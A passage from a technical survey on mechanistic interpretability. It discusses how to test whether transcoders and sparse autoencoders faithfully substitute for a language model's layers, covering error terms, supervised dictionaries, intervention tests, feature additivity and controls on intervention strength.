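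In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran an end-to-end check of this kind on FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that generates images from text. The model starts from random noise and removes it in four steps. Each step is a full run of the network, so errors can grow across steps as well as layers. In the first part of the network, each block has one MLP for text tokens and another for image tokens. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of the 32 MLPs in the first 16 blocks. After training, the FVU was between 0.001 and 0.011 for the text transcoders and between 0.04 and 0.30 for the image transcoders.

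They then replaced all 32 MLPs at once, without error terms, and generated images for 512 prompts. For each prompt they compared the substituted model's final latent, the array of numbers that a decoder turns into a picture, with the original model's. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, had a mean of 0.78 and a median of 0.80. In the images they show, from ten prompts, the substituted model kept the composition, the placement of objects and the style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges differed.

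Mazur and colleagues conclude that their transcoders are faithful enough for circuit analysis. Replacing everything at once was the right way to test whether errors compound, but the similarity of 0.78 is hard to interpret without a reference value, such as the similarity between images that the original model makes from the same noise and different prompts. Their circuits also concern particular behaviours, such as giving an object the requested colour or drawing the requested number of objects, while the similarity is measured over the whole image, so an image could be 95% similar and still have a cup of the wrong colour.

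Their own evaluation of interventions shows how a task-level check could work. Annotators saw pairs of images generated from the same noise, one with an intervention and one without, and answered a fixed question about the difference without knowing which intervention had produced it. Asking the same question about pairs with one image from the original model and one from the substituted model would directly measure how well the substitution preserves the behaviour.

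The number of substitutes matters here too. When Mazur and colleagues intervened on a feature, they used a transcoder only in the MLP containing that feature, so the matching check is a run with that one transcoder in place and the feature at its normal strength. Replacing all 32 MLPs is a much harsher test. Their experiment on reflections comes close to the matching check. Interventions on control features left the image unchanged in every case, which suggests that the swap alone did little visible harm there.

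The effect of token position is easier to overlook. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily, so Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every passage when they studied SAE errors. Prompts in circuit studies are often a single sentence, so error figures from long passages may not apply to them. If the transfer test will substitute only at the last token of the prompt, the fidelity check should also substitute only there.

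Researchers can also run the paired comparison with one substitute, then add more until they reach the number that the transfer test needs. If the task score drops suddenly, either a newly added substitute caused the drop or the accumulated error became too large. If the behaviour survives with six substitutes but fails with twelve, researchers can redesign the transfer test to use only those six.

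### Supervised dictionaries as a reference point

A low task score shows that the substitute has failed, but not why. The SAE may have missed features that the behaviour depends on, or the activation at that site may not split neatly into features for the task, in which case a better SAE wouldn't help. Building a dictionary specifically for the task can help researchers distinguish these two cases.

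Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, describe how Makelov and colleagues (2024) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. In that task the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt: the name of the indirect object, the name of the subject, and the order in which the names appear. A supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute, and it approximates the activation $a(p)$ on prompt $p$ as

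$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_{i,\,v_i(p)}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over the task, $v_i(p)$ is the value of attribute $i$ on this prompt, and $u_{i,\,v_i(p)}$ is the vector for that value. Makelov and colleagues set every weight $\lambda_i$ to 1, on the argument that features for names act like on-off switches. They then compared SAEs with this dictionary on how well each could approximate, control and interpret the model's computation.

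Makelov and colleagues chose their sites from earlier manual work on this one circuit, which limits the method to tasks that somebody has already analysed. SAGE, by Venhoff and colleagues, automates the choice. They take pairs of prompts that differ in a single attribute, estimate how much each connection contributes to the change in the output, and keep the strongest. They handle connections that raise the score separately from those that lower it, so that the groups they manipulate have similar effects. At each chosen site they build a supervised dictionary, fit the weights $\lambda_i$ by least squares, and compare the downstream effects of edits made with the dictionary and with an SAE. They applied SAGE to Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

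If, in the invented case, a supervised dictionary at the same site gives a logit difference of 2.8 and the SAE gives 0.9, then the site can carry the behaviour in a simple form that the SAE failed to capture. If the supervised dictionary also gives 0.9, the researcher should suspect the site or the list of attributes before the SAE.

The reference point has its own weaknesses. Venhoff and colleagues call their features approximate ground truth, but the researcher chooses the attributes, and the sum assumes that each attribute contributes separately. If the model uses a combination that isn't on the list, the dictionary will miss it. To reduce training, SAGE also uses SAEs trained on the residual stream to reconstruct the outputs of individual attention heads. This is another approximation, so a bad score could come from that step. A supervised dictionary is also specific to its task, so the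 researcher needs a second one if the transfer test moves to a task with different attributes.

### How error terms make the two models agree

Many studies run their substitutes with error terms added back. For a transcoder on a single prompt, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store the input $h$ and output $F(h)$ of each MLP.
2. Run the transcoder $G$ on the stored input and compute the error $\varepsilon = F(h) - G(h)$.
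3. Run the model again with $G$ in the MLP's place and add the stored $\varepsilon$ to its output.

The first substituted layer still receives its original input $h$, so its output is $G(h) + \varepsilon = F(h)$, as in the original model. The next layer therefore also receives its original input, and so does every later layer. The final logits match the original model's apart from rounding.

Ameisen and colleagues build their local replacement model this way. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the denominators that the model uses to rescale activations, at their values on the prompt. With these fixed, one feature's contribution to another's input is linear, and a researcher can trace it through the network. The resulting model is specific to one prompt, and each new prompt needs new errors and frozen values.

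The match gives no information about the quality of the transcoder. If $G$ outputs zero for every input, then $\varepsilon = F(h)$, and the local replacement model still reproduces the original exactly. It would also do so with a dictionary of random directions. When Mazur and colleagues trace circuits, their code skips the transcoders' forward pass and returns the stored output of the original MLP, which is legitimate because the result is the same by definition.

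They also measured the agreement on the same 512 prompts, building the local replacement model at one of the four denoising steps and running the original network for the others. The average cosine similarity was 0.985 for the first step, 0.998 for the second, and higher still for the last two. The same transcoders gave 0.78 without error terms, although in that test they were active at all four steps. The small remaining gap comes from rounding, which the later steps amplify. A correct implementation should match almost perfectly, so this test can detect a programming mistake, but only the 0.78 is evidence of fidelity.

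The stored error also doesn't change when something else does. If a researcher edits an earlier feature so that the input becomes $h'$, the substituted layer produces

$$G(h') + \varepsilon = F(h) + \big[G(h') - G(h)\big]$$

while the original layer would produce $F(h')$. The error term supplies the correct starting value, but the response to the edit comes entirely from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues accordingly warn that an exact match does not guarantee the same mechanism.

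With an SAE, one can also recompute the error on every run from the incoming activation. The SAE's output plus this error always equals that activation, so the splice has no effect on any prompt, even after an edit to an earlier layer. Papers should therefore state whether they store the errors, recompute them or leave them out. If they store or recompute them, the unedited model's accuracy "with the SAE in place" is the same as the original model's.

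### What happens when researchers remove the errors

Marks and colleagues treat each error term as a node in the circuit, alongside the features, so they can measure its effect. Their main test used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and covered four kinds of subject-verb agreement, including agreement across a clause that separates the subject from the verb. They found circuits of increasing size and plotted faithfulness for three versions: one with all error nodes available, one without the errors of the attention and MLP SAEs, and one without any errors.

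With errors available, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues caution that this comparison is unfair to neurons, because an error node counts as a single node but is a whole vector that can hold a great deal of information. The severe disruption mentioned earlier came from removing the residual-stream errors. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm.

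The highest point of such a curve is useful in its own right. As the circuit grows to include every feature, with the errors still removed, its score approaches

$$f_{\max} = \frac{m(M_{-\varepsilon}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M_{-\varepsilon}$ is the full model without its error terms. This is the paired task check in another form. In the invented case, with a floor of zero, $f_{\max}$ is 0.9/3.0, or 0.30, and a transferred circuit that scores 0.28 has recovered nearly everything the substitute left. A circuit can exceed this value, just as it can exceed 1, but it is still the natural reference. Marks and colleagues ablate the errors to their averages, and setting them to zero instead could give a different ceiling.

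*RelP* (2025) repeats the agreement test with another method of estimating which nodes matter. It reports the same pattern, in which removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupts the behaviour and removing the other errors has a smaller effect. This makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of how Marks and colleagues chose their nodes, but it gives little evidence about other tasks or models much larger than Pythia-70M.

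Some studies leave out SAE error terms to make a comparison fair. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds feature circuits by sparse regression, and compares it with a method from Marks and colleagues on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The study removes the error terms from the Marks method's setting so that both methods use only features. This is reasonable, since error terms would give the Marks method an advantage from components that can't be interpreted. But a low score for that method could mean either that it chose a poor circuit or that the missing error terms mattered on CoLA. Scoring the full model without error terms would distinguish these two explanations.

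The same study also ablates connections between features by setting their coefficients to zero in a linear surrogate that predicts the model's output. It concludes that a small set of connections governs the model's predictions. But this test shows only which connections govern the surrogate's predictions, so the conclusion depends on how well the surrogate fits the model on CoLA.

### What the errors contain

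The evidence indicates that the errors are more systematic than small random noise, whose effects might average out over many prompts. However, an early claim about how harmful they are did not hold up. Engels and colleagues recount that Gurnee (2024) inserted SAE reconstructions into a model and compared the resulting loss with the loss after random perturbations of equal length. The SAE errors increased the loss more, and Gurnee called them pathological.

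Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) and Lee and Heimersheim (2024) then used a different baseline, perturbing activations in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen activations, and the excess damage disappeared. A likely reason is that a random direction has little overlap with the directions in which real activations vary, which are the ones later layers respond to. Gurnee's result is therefore better evidence that random noise is a weak baseline than that SAEs have a special defect.

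Engels and colleagues studied the errors directly, calling them "dark matter". They used SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, and fitted linear maps from each activation to the SAE's error on it. The maps explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, depending on the SAE.

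They then split each error into the part that the linear map predicts and the remainder, which they call nonlinear error. In one experiment, they put SAE reconstructions into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and added back one part of the error at a time. Each part recovered the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part.

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error seem to differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. In the middle layers, larger SAEs also had about as much nonlinear error as smaller ones when the number of active features was held fixed. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part contains features that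 larger SAEs would learn, while much of the nonlinear part may not consist of such features.

SAE errors depend on the activation and so on the prompt, which is the most relevant finding for a task-level check. Prompts built from one template produce similar activations, so their errors are probably similar, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not cancel them. A bigger SAE may not help either, because Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones. If those tokens include the subject of the sentence in an agreement task, every SAE in the family may damage the behaviour. These are inferences, since Engels and colleagues measured errors on general text, not on named tasks.

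### Stating how much of an effect runs through error terms

A circuit that includes error nodes explains only part of the behaviour in interpretable terms, and a paper should report how large the remaining part is. There are several ways to compute this, and they measure different things.

Ameisen and colleagues compute a replacement score from the graph of a single prompt. They take the absolute value of every connection and rescale the connections so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the connections along it. Error nodes have no inputs in this graph, so every path to the output begins at either a prompt token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from paths beginning at prompt tokens.

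Suppose 70% of the output's input comes from feature A and 30% from an error, and half of feature A's input comes from the prompt and half from an earlier error. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so 65% of the influence begins at errors, although the output's largest direct input is a feature. Ameisen and colleagues also report a completeness score, which gives partial credit based on how much of each important node's direct input comes from something other than an error. In one of their example graphs, the cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Reporting only completeness would have hidden most of the difference.

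Mazur and colleagues use signed contributions, which add up to the value they want to explain. For features in the image stream, earlier features carried 46% of that value in their simplified graphs, error nodes 30% and the model's inputs 12%, while the rest was lost in simplification. For features in the text stream, earlier features carried 84%. Only part of the 30% from error nodes reflects a defect of the substitute, namely the transcoders' reconstruction errors. The other part comes from features that were not traced further because the search had reached its limit.

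Both of these are attributions within a linearised model. A direct measurement removes the errors and records the loss:

$$E = \frac{m(M) - m(M_{-\varepsilon})}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} = 1 - f_{\max}$$

In the invented case $E$ is 0.70. $E$ and the corresponding figure for features need not add up to 1, so we can't infer that features carry the other 30%. In Marks and colleagues' agreement tests, ablating a few features eliminated the model's performance even with every error left in place, but removing the residual-stream errors also severely disrupted performance. The behaviour depended on both, much as a product falls to zero when either of its factors does.

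The clearest report therefore gives $E$, the raw scores behind it, the sites and positions where the researcher removed the errors, and the value that replaced them. If it also gives an attribution share, it should specify whether the contributions are signed or absolute and whether the error nodes include anything besides reconstruction error. For the invented case, one sentence would be enough: "Setting the residual-stream errors to their averages at all 12 layers and all token positions lowers the mean logit difference from 3.0 to 0.9, against a floor of 0."

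## Testing whether the substitute works in the same way

A substitute can pass every check so far and still produce the behaviour through different steps than the original. One program can multiply 7 by 12 by adding 7 twelve times, and another by long multiplication, and comparing their answers can't tell them apart. Fidelity measures have the same limitation because they compare only activations or outputs. A circuit found in the substituted model may therefore describe a computation that the original never performs.

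This is the basis of a philosophical objection to explaining a stand-in. An explanation may be true of the substituted model but not of the original, and no further detail about the stand-in can show whether it is true of both. But the objection doesn't rule out stand-ins. Engineers learn about aircraft from models in wind tunnels because they have checked that the model and the aircraft respond alike to the changes that matter. Researchers similarly need evidence that the two models respond alike when something inside them changes, as well as evidence that they agree when nothing is changed.

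### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the problem became serious when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders. A transcoder replaces the original layer's computation, which an SAE leaves in place, so it can produce the right output using a different mechanism from the original.

To show this, Olah used a network small enough to understand completely. It takes the absolute value of each entry of a vector:

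$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each entry of the input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. Olah trained a transcoder to predict $y$ from $x$ using few active features, and it recovered almost exactly the two features per entry that the network uses.

Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, recur in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on $p$ and outputs $p$:

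$$y \mathrel{+}= p\,\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three entries shifted so that they no longer fired on $p$. The original network does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder introduced the single feature for $p$. This feature lowers the training loss because $p$ now needs one active feature instead of three. Such features need both repeated data and a penalty on active features, and Olah found that the product of the two determines whether they form.

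As an invented example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and suppose no other feature fires. On $p$, the original and the transcoder both output (1, 1, 1) in the first three entries. If the first entry of the input drops to 0.9, the original outputs (0.9, 1, 1) but the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder therefore responds wrongly to a small change in the input, even though its reconstruction error on $p$ is zero.

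The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, captures this difference. At $p$, the original's Jacobian for the first three entries has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's has ones everywhere. Olah therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises the gap:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Calculating whole Jacobians takes a lot of compute, so Olah multiplied both Jacobians by a random vector and compared the results. On average, this gives the same answer as comparing the whole Jacobians, up to a constant. The memorising feature disappeared, but the features for the three entries stayed slightly distorted.

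Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to give its claims low confidence. A transcoder could also satisfy the new term in an unintended way, by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the derivatives while hardly firing. A perfect match may not be desirable either, because if a model stores more features than it has neurons, each neuron serves several features, and the Jacobian will contain small terms from features unrelated to the current input. A readable substitute should leave those terms out. Researchers could still compare the Jacobians as a check after training, along a few directions and on the prompts from the transfer test, but there is no established passing threshold.

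Real training text contains many repeated passages, so features that memorise passages could also arise outside the toy example. But language models memorise some passages too, and a feature that reproduces one of these may accurately reflect the original model. Finding such a feature is therefore a reason to test it, but isn't by itself evidence of a fault.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

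Olah points out that the divergence is limited when each transcoder replaces a single layer, because it has to match the real output after every nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to have the same memory contents after every step would probably be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders must match every MLP's output too, but the constraint is weaker because a feature at the first layer can supply part of the tenth layer's output without using anything the layers between have computed.

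A hand-built network with two layers makes the danger concrete. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The same answer is available in one step, from four features that read only the inputs:

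$$i = \sum_{s,t\,\in\,\{1,-1\}} \text{ReLU}\big(s(a-b) + t(c-d) - 3\big)$$

A cross-layer transcoder can put features like these at the first layer and let them write directly to the second layer's output. In an informal experiment on this network, cross-layer transcoders under enough sparsity pressure did much the same, reconstructing both layers perfectly with no second-layer features active. Transcoders limited to one layer each kept the second step.

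The training loss encourages this. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use for feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$\lambda \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where the norm covers the feature's output vectors for all layers joined end to end. If a feature writes vectors of length 1 to nine layers, the joined vector has length 3. Nine separate features that each write to one layer have lengths that add up to 9. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature pays almost nothing for writing to more layers. No term in the loss rewards keeping an intermediate step.

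A shallow shortcut usually needs far more features in total than a computation in steps, but training may still favour the shortcut because the penalty falls only on active features. A lookup table can be enormous and still have only one or two entries active on any input. It is uncertain whether such a table is practical for the computations in a real language model, because the toy example has only 16 possible inputs.

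A transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task, so a shortcut matters even if its outputs are right. Another objection is that a wrong mechanism matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, so the experiment should have tried inputs other than 1 and −1. But two mechanisms can agree on every input and still differ, so correct outputs on more inputs would not show that the transcoder works the way the model does.

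The formulas above partly support both sides. The shortcut matches the original for all values between −1 and 1, not just for the 16 original inputs, so an unusual input can reveal the difference only if it has a value outside that range. For example, at $a = 2$, $b = -1$, $c = d = 1$, the original outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. Intervening reveals the difference even on an ordinary input. On (1, −1, 1, −1), setting $e$ to 0 in the original makes $i$ fall from 1 to 0, but in the shortcut $i$ stays at 1 because it doesn't depend on $e$.

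There are signs of skipping in real language models, but no proof. In the per-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature on the Copenhagen prompt, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, and they say this omission would be mechanistic unfaithfulness if the original model works that way. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders have often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. Skipping would produce this pattern. However, the early layers may actually do more of the computation, and per-layer transcoders may add steps that the model doesn't take. One suggested remedy is to penalise the output vectors for each layer separately, but someone who tried it on Qwen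 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across the layers.

### The intervention test

The most direct test of mechanistic agreement makes the same change in both models and compares what happens:

1. Choose a feature or direction, a prompt and a token position, and decide how large the change will be.
2. Make the change in the substituted model, subtract the unchanged run, and record the difference $\Delta_{\text{sub}}$ in later activations or logits. This is the prediction.
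3. Make the same change in the original model by adding the same vector at the same place, and record $\Delta_{\text{orig}}$ in the same way.
4. Compare the direction of the two differences, their size, and which outputs they affect.

Direction and size need one number each:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{sub}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{orig}}}{\|\Delta_{\text{sub}}\|\,\|\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|}, \qquad r = \frac{\|\Delta_{\text{sub}}\|}{\|\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|}$$

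Together they determine the normalised squared error:

$$\frac{\|\Delta_{\text{sub}}-\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2}{\|\Delta_{\text{orig}}\|^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos\theta$$

In the invented memorising example, the cosine is 0.58, the predicted change is 1.73 times as long as the actual change, and the error is 2. The list of affected outputs is the easiest result to interpret. It shows that the transcoder predicts changes in two entries that don't change. The test compares each model's changed run with its own unchanged run, so it also works when stored error terms make the two models' unchanged runs identical.

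Ameisen and colleagues applied the idea in several ways. In their case studies, they built a graph of how features influence one another on a prompt, reversed the sign of a group of features in the original model, and checked whether downstream features and outputs changed as the graph predicted. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, on the sum 36+59, one path computed the last digit and others the approximate size. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path, as the graph predicted, and left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92. The predicted path was disrupted again, but the model answered 91.

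They also ran a broader check on 20 prompts, ablating every feature in each graph and measuring how much the activations of downstream features changed. The rank correlation between the graph's influence scores and these changes was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order of size. The influence scores have no sign, so the comparison used absolute changes and provides no evidence about whether effects went in the predicted direction.

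Their most general test compared the inner states of the two models. They froze attention patterns in both and disturbed one token position, either by changing an upstream feature, by adding a feature's input direction, or by adding a random direction. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. By the identity above, the lowest error possible at that cosine is 0.36, so most of the disagreement at that distance is in direction. (This is approximate, since both figures are averages.)

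Further downstream, agreement was much worse and the predicted sizes were badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is that their local replacement model lacks the working normalisation steps that rescale activations in the original. The largest dictionaries reconstruct activations best, but they showed slightly worse agreement in direction and much larger errors in size. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosines, so this test gives no sign that skipping steps made the cross-layer version much less faithful to the original mechanism. But the test disturbs one point and measures the total effect downstream, which is a poor way to detect a missing step between the two.

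### What an effect in the original model establishes

Measuring an effect in the original model shows that the effect is not an artefact of the substitute's other layers, which partly answers the philosophical objection. How much the measurement confirms about the mechanism depends on the prediction being tested.

Ameisen and colleagues say that interventions are nearly guaranteed to confirm a direct link from one feature to a later one. With attention frozen, the first feature's direct effect on the second is a fixed linear calculation, and the researcher performs the same calculation when reading the second feature's activation in the original model. If a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a token, then suppressing A is almost certain to lower B, so only the effects on C and on the token test the graph. Some of the correlation of 0.72 presumably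 comes from such direct links.

Confirming that suppressing A lowers C does not show that the effect runs through B, because the same thing would happen if A acted on C directly and B were an artifact of the graph. To check, a researcher can suppress A while holding B at its original value. If C then stays where it was, the effect runs through B, but if C falls as far as before, B is not a necessary step. In the hand-built network, the equivalent test is to hold the first layer's outputs fixed while changing the inputs, which leaves $i$ unchanged in the original but not in the shortcut.

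The choice of intervention can also make confirmation easier. Setting a feature to zero often had too little effect on the output, so Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed its sign. In their acronym study, one group of features had only a minor effect at −1 times its normal activation and needed −5 times for a larger one. The team also tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect. They acknowledge that these choices are partly ad hoc and that the validation is coarse. In a stricter test, researchers would fix the strength and layers in advance and report every intervention.

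Large interventions can also produce their effect through a pathway that the intact model does not normally use for the behaviour. If attention is frozen, the test would not detect a substitute that is wrong about how a feature changes what later tokens attend to. For a behaviour that depends on attention, researchers should repeat the test in the original model with attention free to change.

### Whether the effects of features add up

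A circuit usually contains many features, and the simplest prediction for changing several at once is the sum of their separate effects. That prediction fails if the features interact. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how badly. For each prompt they took the activation at one layer and token position, found the 16 most active SAE features, and removed different subsets of them. The rest of the activation stayed as it was, including the SAE's error. They recorded the behaviour $g(S)$ with subset $S$ left in place for 384 random subsets, fitted

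$$g(S) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i$$

to 256 of them, and tested the fit on the other 128. Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best sum $\hat{g}$ leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S)-\hat{g}(S))^2\big]}{\text{Var}\big[g(S)\big]}$$

An $\text{SAR}_1$ of 0 means that the effects add up exactly. Suppose a behaviour scores 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Neither feature has any effect alone, yet $\text{SAR}_1$ is only 1/3, because a sum can still explain two thirds of the variance. Interactions can therefore be strong even when $\text{SAR}_1$ is well below 1.

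The main tests covered six behaviours, such as subject-verb agreement and factual recall, in Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. Sums worked well at the main layer for each model, where the median $\text{SAR}_1$ was between 0.015 and 0.082. They worked less well in earlier layers. For factual recall in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.27 at layer 8 but 0.055 at layer 24. Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Sums did much worse when Ma and colleagues added a steering direction at each of 16 layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on exam questions. The unexplained share was 0.64, and pair terms reduced it to 0.39.

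They also asked whether better reconstruction makes joint effects more predictable. Across six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B, they correlated two possible warning signs, FVU and $\text{SAR}_1$, with two kinds of mistake, sign error and selection regret. Sign error is how often the sum gives the wrong sign for the change in behaviour when a set of features is removed. Selection regret is how far the subset ranked highest by the sum falls short of the best subset tested.

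| Correlation between | Copying a name | Subject-verb agreement | Indirect object identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU and sign error | −0.080 | −0.114 | −0.013 |
| SAR₁ and sign error | 0.269 | 0.430 | 0.396 |
| FVU and selection regret | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| SAR₁ and selection regret | 0.220 | 0.235 | 0.199 |

FVU barely predicted either mistake. If anything, activations with a worse reconstruction had slightly fewer sign errors. This supports checking fidelity and joint behaviour separately, but the comparison favours $\text{SAR}_1$, which we would expect to correlate somewhat with the mistakes because both come from the same fitted sums. FVU also had little chance to predict mistakes, because every intervention kept the SAE's error in place. It might have predicted more if Ma and colleagues had removed that error.

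Given these results, a wrong prediction for a group of features in the intervention test could mean that the substitute has the wrong mechanism, or that the researcher summed individual effects that don't combine additively. Running the group intervention in the substituted model avoids the second problem, since the model computes the interactions itself. Testing features singly and in pairs before testing the whole group also helps, as does making a smaller change. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, sums of individual effects fitted better in eight of nine settings.

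### Choosing what to hold equal

A comparison between two interventions also depends on what the researcher means by equal strength. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied this with pairs of sentences that call for "is" and "are". They took a fixed group of SAE features, computed how the group's contribution differed between the two sentences, and added the difference to the model's activations on one of them. If the model then preferred the other sentence's verb, the intervention had switched the answer. (They call this a "transfer", but it has nothing to do with whether a circuit transfers.)

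The dictionary stayed fixed, but the strength of each feature can be computed with the SAE's own encoder or with a least-squares fit restricted to the same active features. The resulting interventions differ in length as well as direction, so Zhang and colleagues rescaled the least-squares version to match the encoder version on one of three measures: the total length of the added vectors, their length at each token position, or the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the intervention.

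Whether the two versions appeared to disagree depended on which quantity was matched. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1 8B, the encoder version switched the answer 175 times. When total length was matched, the least-squares version missed 11 of those switches and made one that the encoder version did not. When KL divergence was matched instead, the two versions agreed on every input, and the average gap between their effects fell from 0.181 to 0.021 logits.

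No control was best in every case. On 24 inputs that test the choice between "himself" and "herself", matching length at each position gave the smallest gap, 0.012, against 0.047 for KL divergence and 0.085 for total length. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues could not estimate a confidence interval.

Matching KL divergence also makes the comparison partly circular, because it uses part of the result to set up the comparison. If "is" and "are" share nearly all the probability, the divergence depends only on how much probability moves between them. Two interventions that push in the same direction and match on divergence must then have almost the same effect. Leaving the two verbs out of the calculation reduces this circularity. The gap on the Llama inputs was then still only 0.029, so circularity does not seem to explain most of the agreement, although other words in the vocabulary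 may carry some of the same information. On the gender task, leaving out the two answers made the gap larger than it was without rescaling.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed alternative codes for Gemma-2-9B whose overall reconstruction was at least as good as the encoder's. The resulting interventions had the same length as the encoder's at every position, but their directions were as different as possible. On the 478 of 504 inputs where KL divergence could later be matched, the two versions' effects differed by 0.752 logits on average before this matching. Equal reconstruction and equal length therefore don't guarantee equal effects. Matching the divergence reduced the average difference to 0.028 logits.

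These experiments compare interventions within one model, and Zhang and colleagues stress that agreement with the encoder is not a standard of faithfulness. The lesson also applies to comparisons between an original model and its substitute, though this is an inference. The main result should come from adding the same vector to both models without rescaling, because a difference in effect size is part of what the test is meant to detect. Matching KL divergence first would remove that difference. Matching it afterwards can show whether the models still differ once the effect sizes are equal.

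### Unusual inputs and deleted words

Researchers can change a model's input as well as intervene on its internal state. Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function, which would produce large errors on unfamiliar text. Their example is a request for malware written in scrambled letters and odd capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so they could not trace why the model refused.

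For a planned transfer test, useful unusual inputs keep the rule behind the behaviour and change everything else. For subject-verb agreement, these could include invented nouns or rare sentence structures that the original model still handles correctly. The researcher leaves out the error terms, as in the paired comparison. If the substitute fails on these inputs, its circuit may apply only to familiar text. If it succeeds, this is modest evidence of a shared mechanism, because the shortcut in the hand-built network also worked well beyond the 16 inputs it needed to cover.

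Another test is to compare which parts of the input each model relies on. *Surrogate Fidelity* (ICML 2026) used this test to study whether open models can stand in for closed ones, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. On tasks with two possible answers, the study deleted parts of the input one at a time and measured how the log-odds of the model's answer changed. It covered eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Models that gave the same answer often relied on different parts of the input, so agreement on answers substantially overstated how similarly the models used the input.

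Internal measurements (attention patterns and the sizes of the models' responses to perturbation) were very similar across models, but they only weakly predicted which parts of the input had a causal effect. *Surrogate Fidelity* concludes that matching predictions are necessary but not sufficient for applying an explanation of one model to another.

A substitute is fitted to the original model's activations, so the mismatch is probably smaller than between separately trained models. But the same test takes little compute and doesn't require choosing a feature, layer or strength. On "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the researcher deletes or replaces one word at a time and records the change in the logit difference between "are" and "is" in both models. If the original depends on "keys" and the substituted model depends equally on "to the", they choose the verb based on different words,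 and a circuit from the substituted model is unlikely to explain the original.

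## Choosing controls, from random dictionaries to circuits built by hand

The scores from the earlier checks are hard to interpret without a comparison. A cosine similarity of 0.8 between two models' responses to an intervention is good evidence only if a bad substitute would have scored lower. Researchers can test this by running the same check on negative controls, which should fail it, and positive controls, which should pass.

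### What each control rules out

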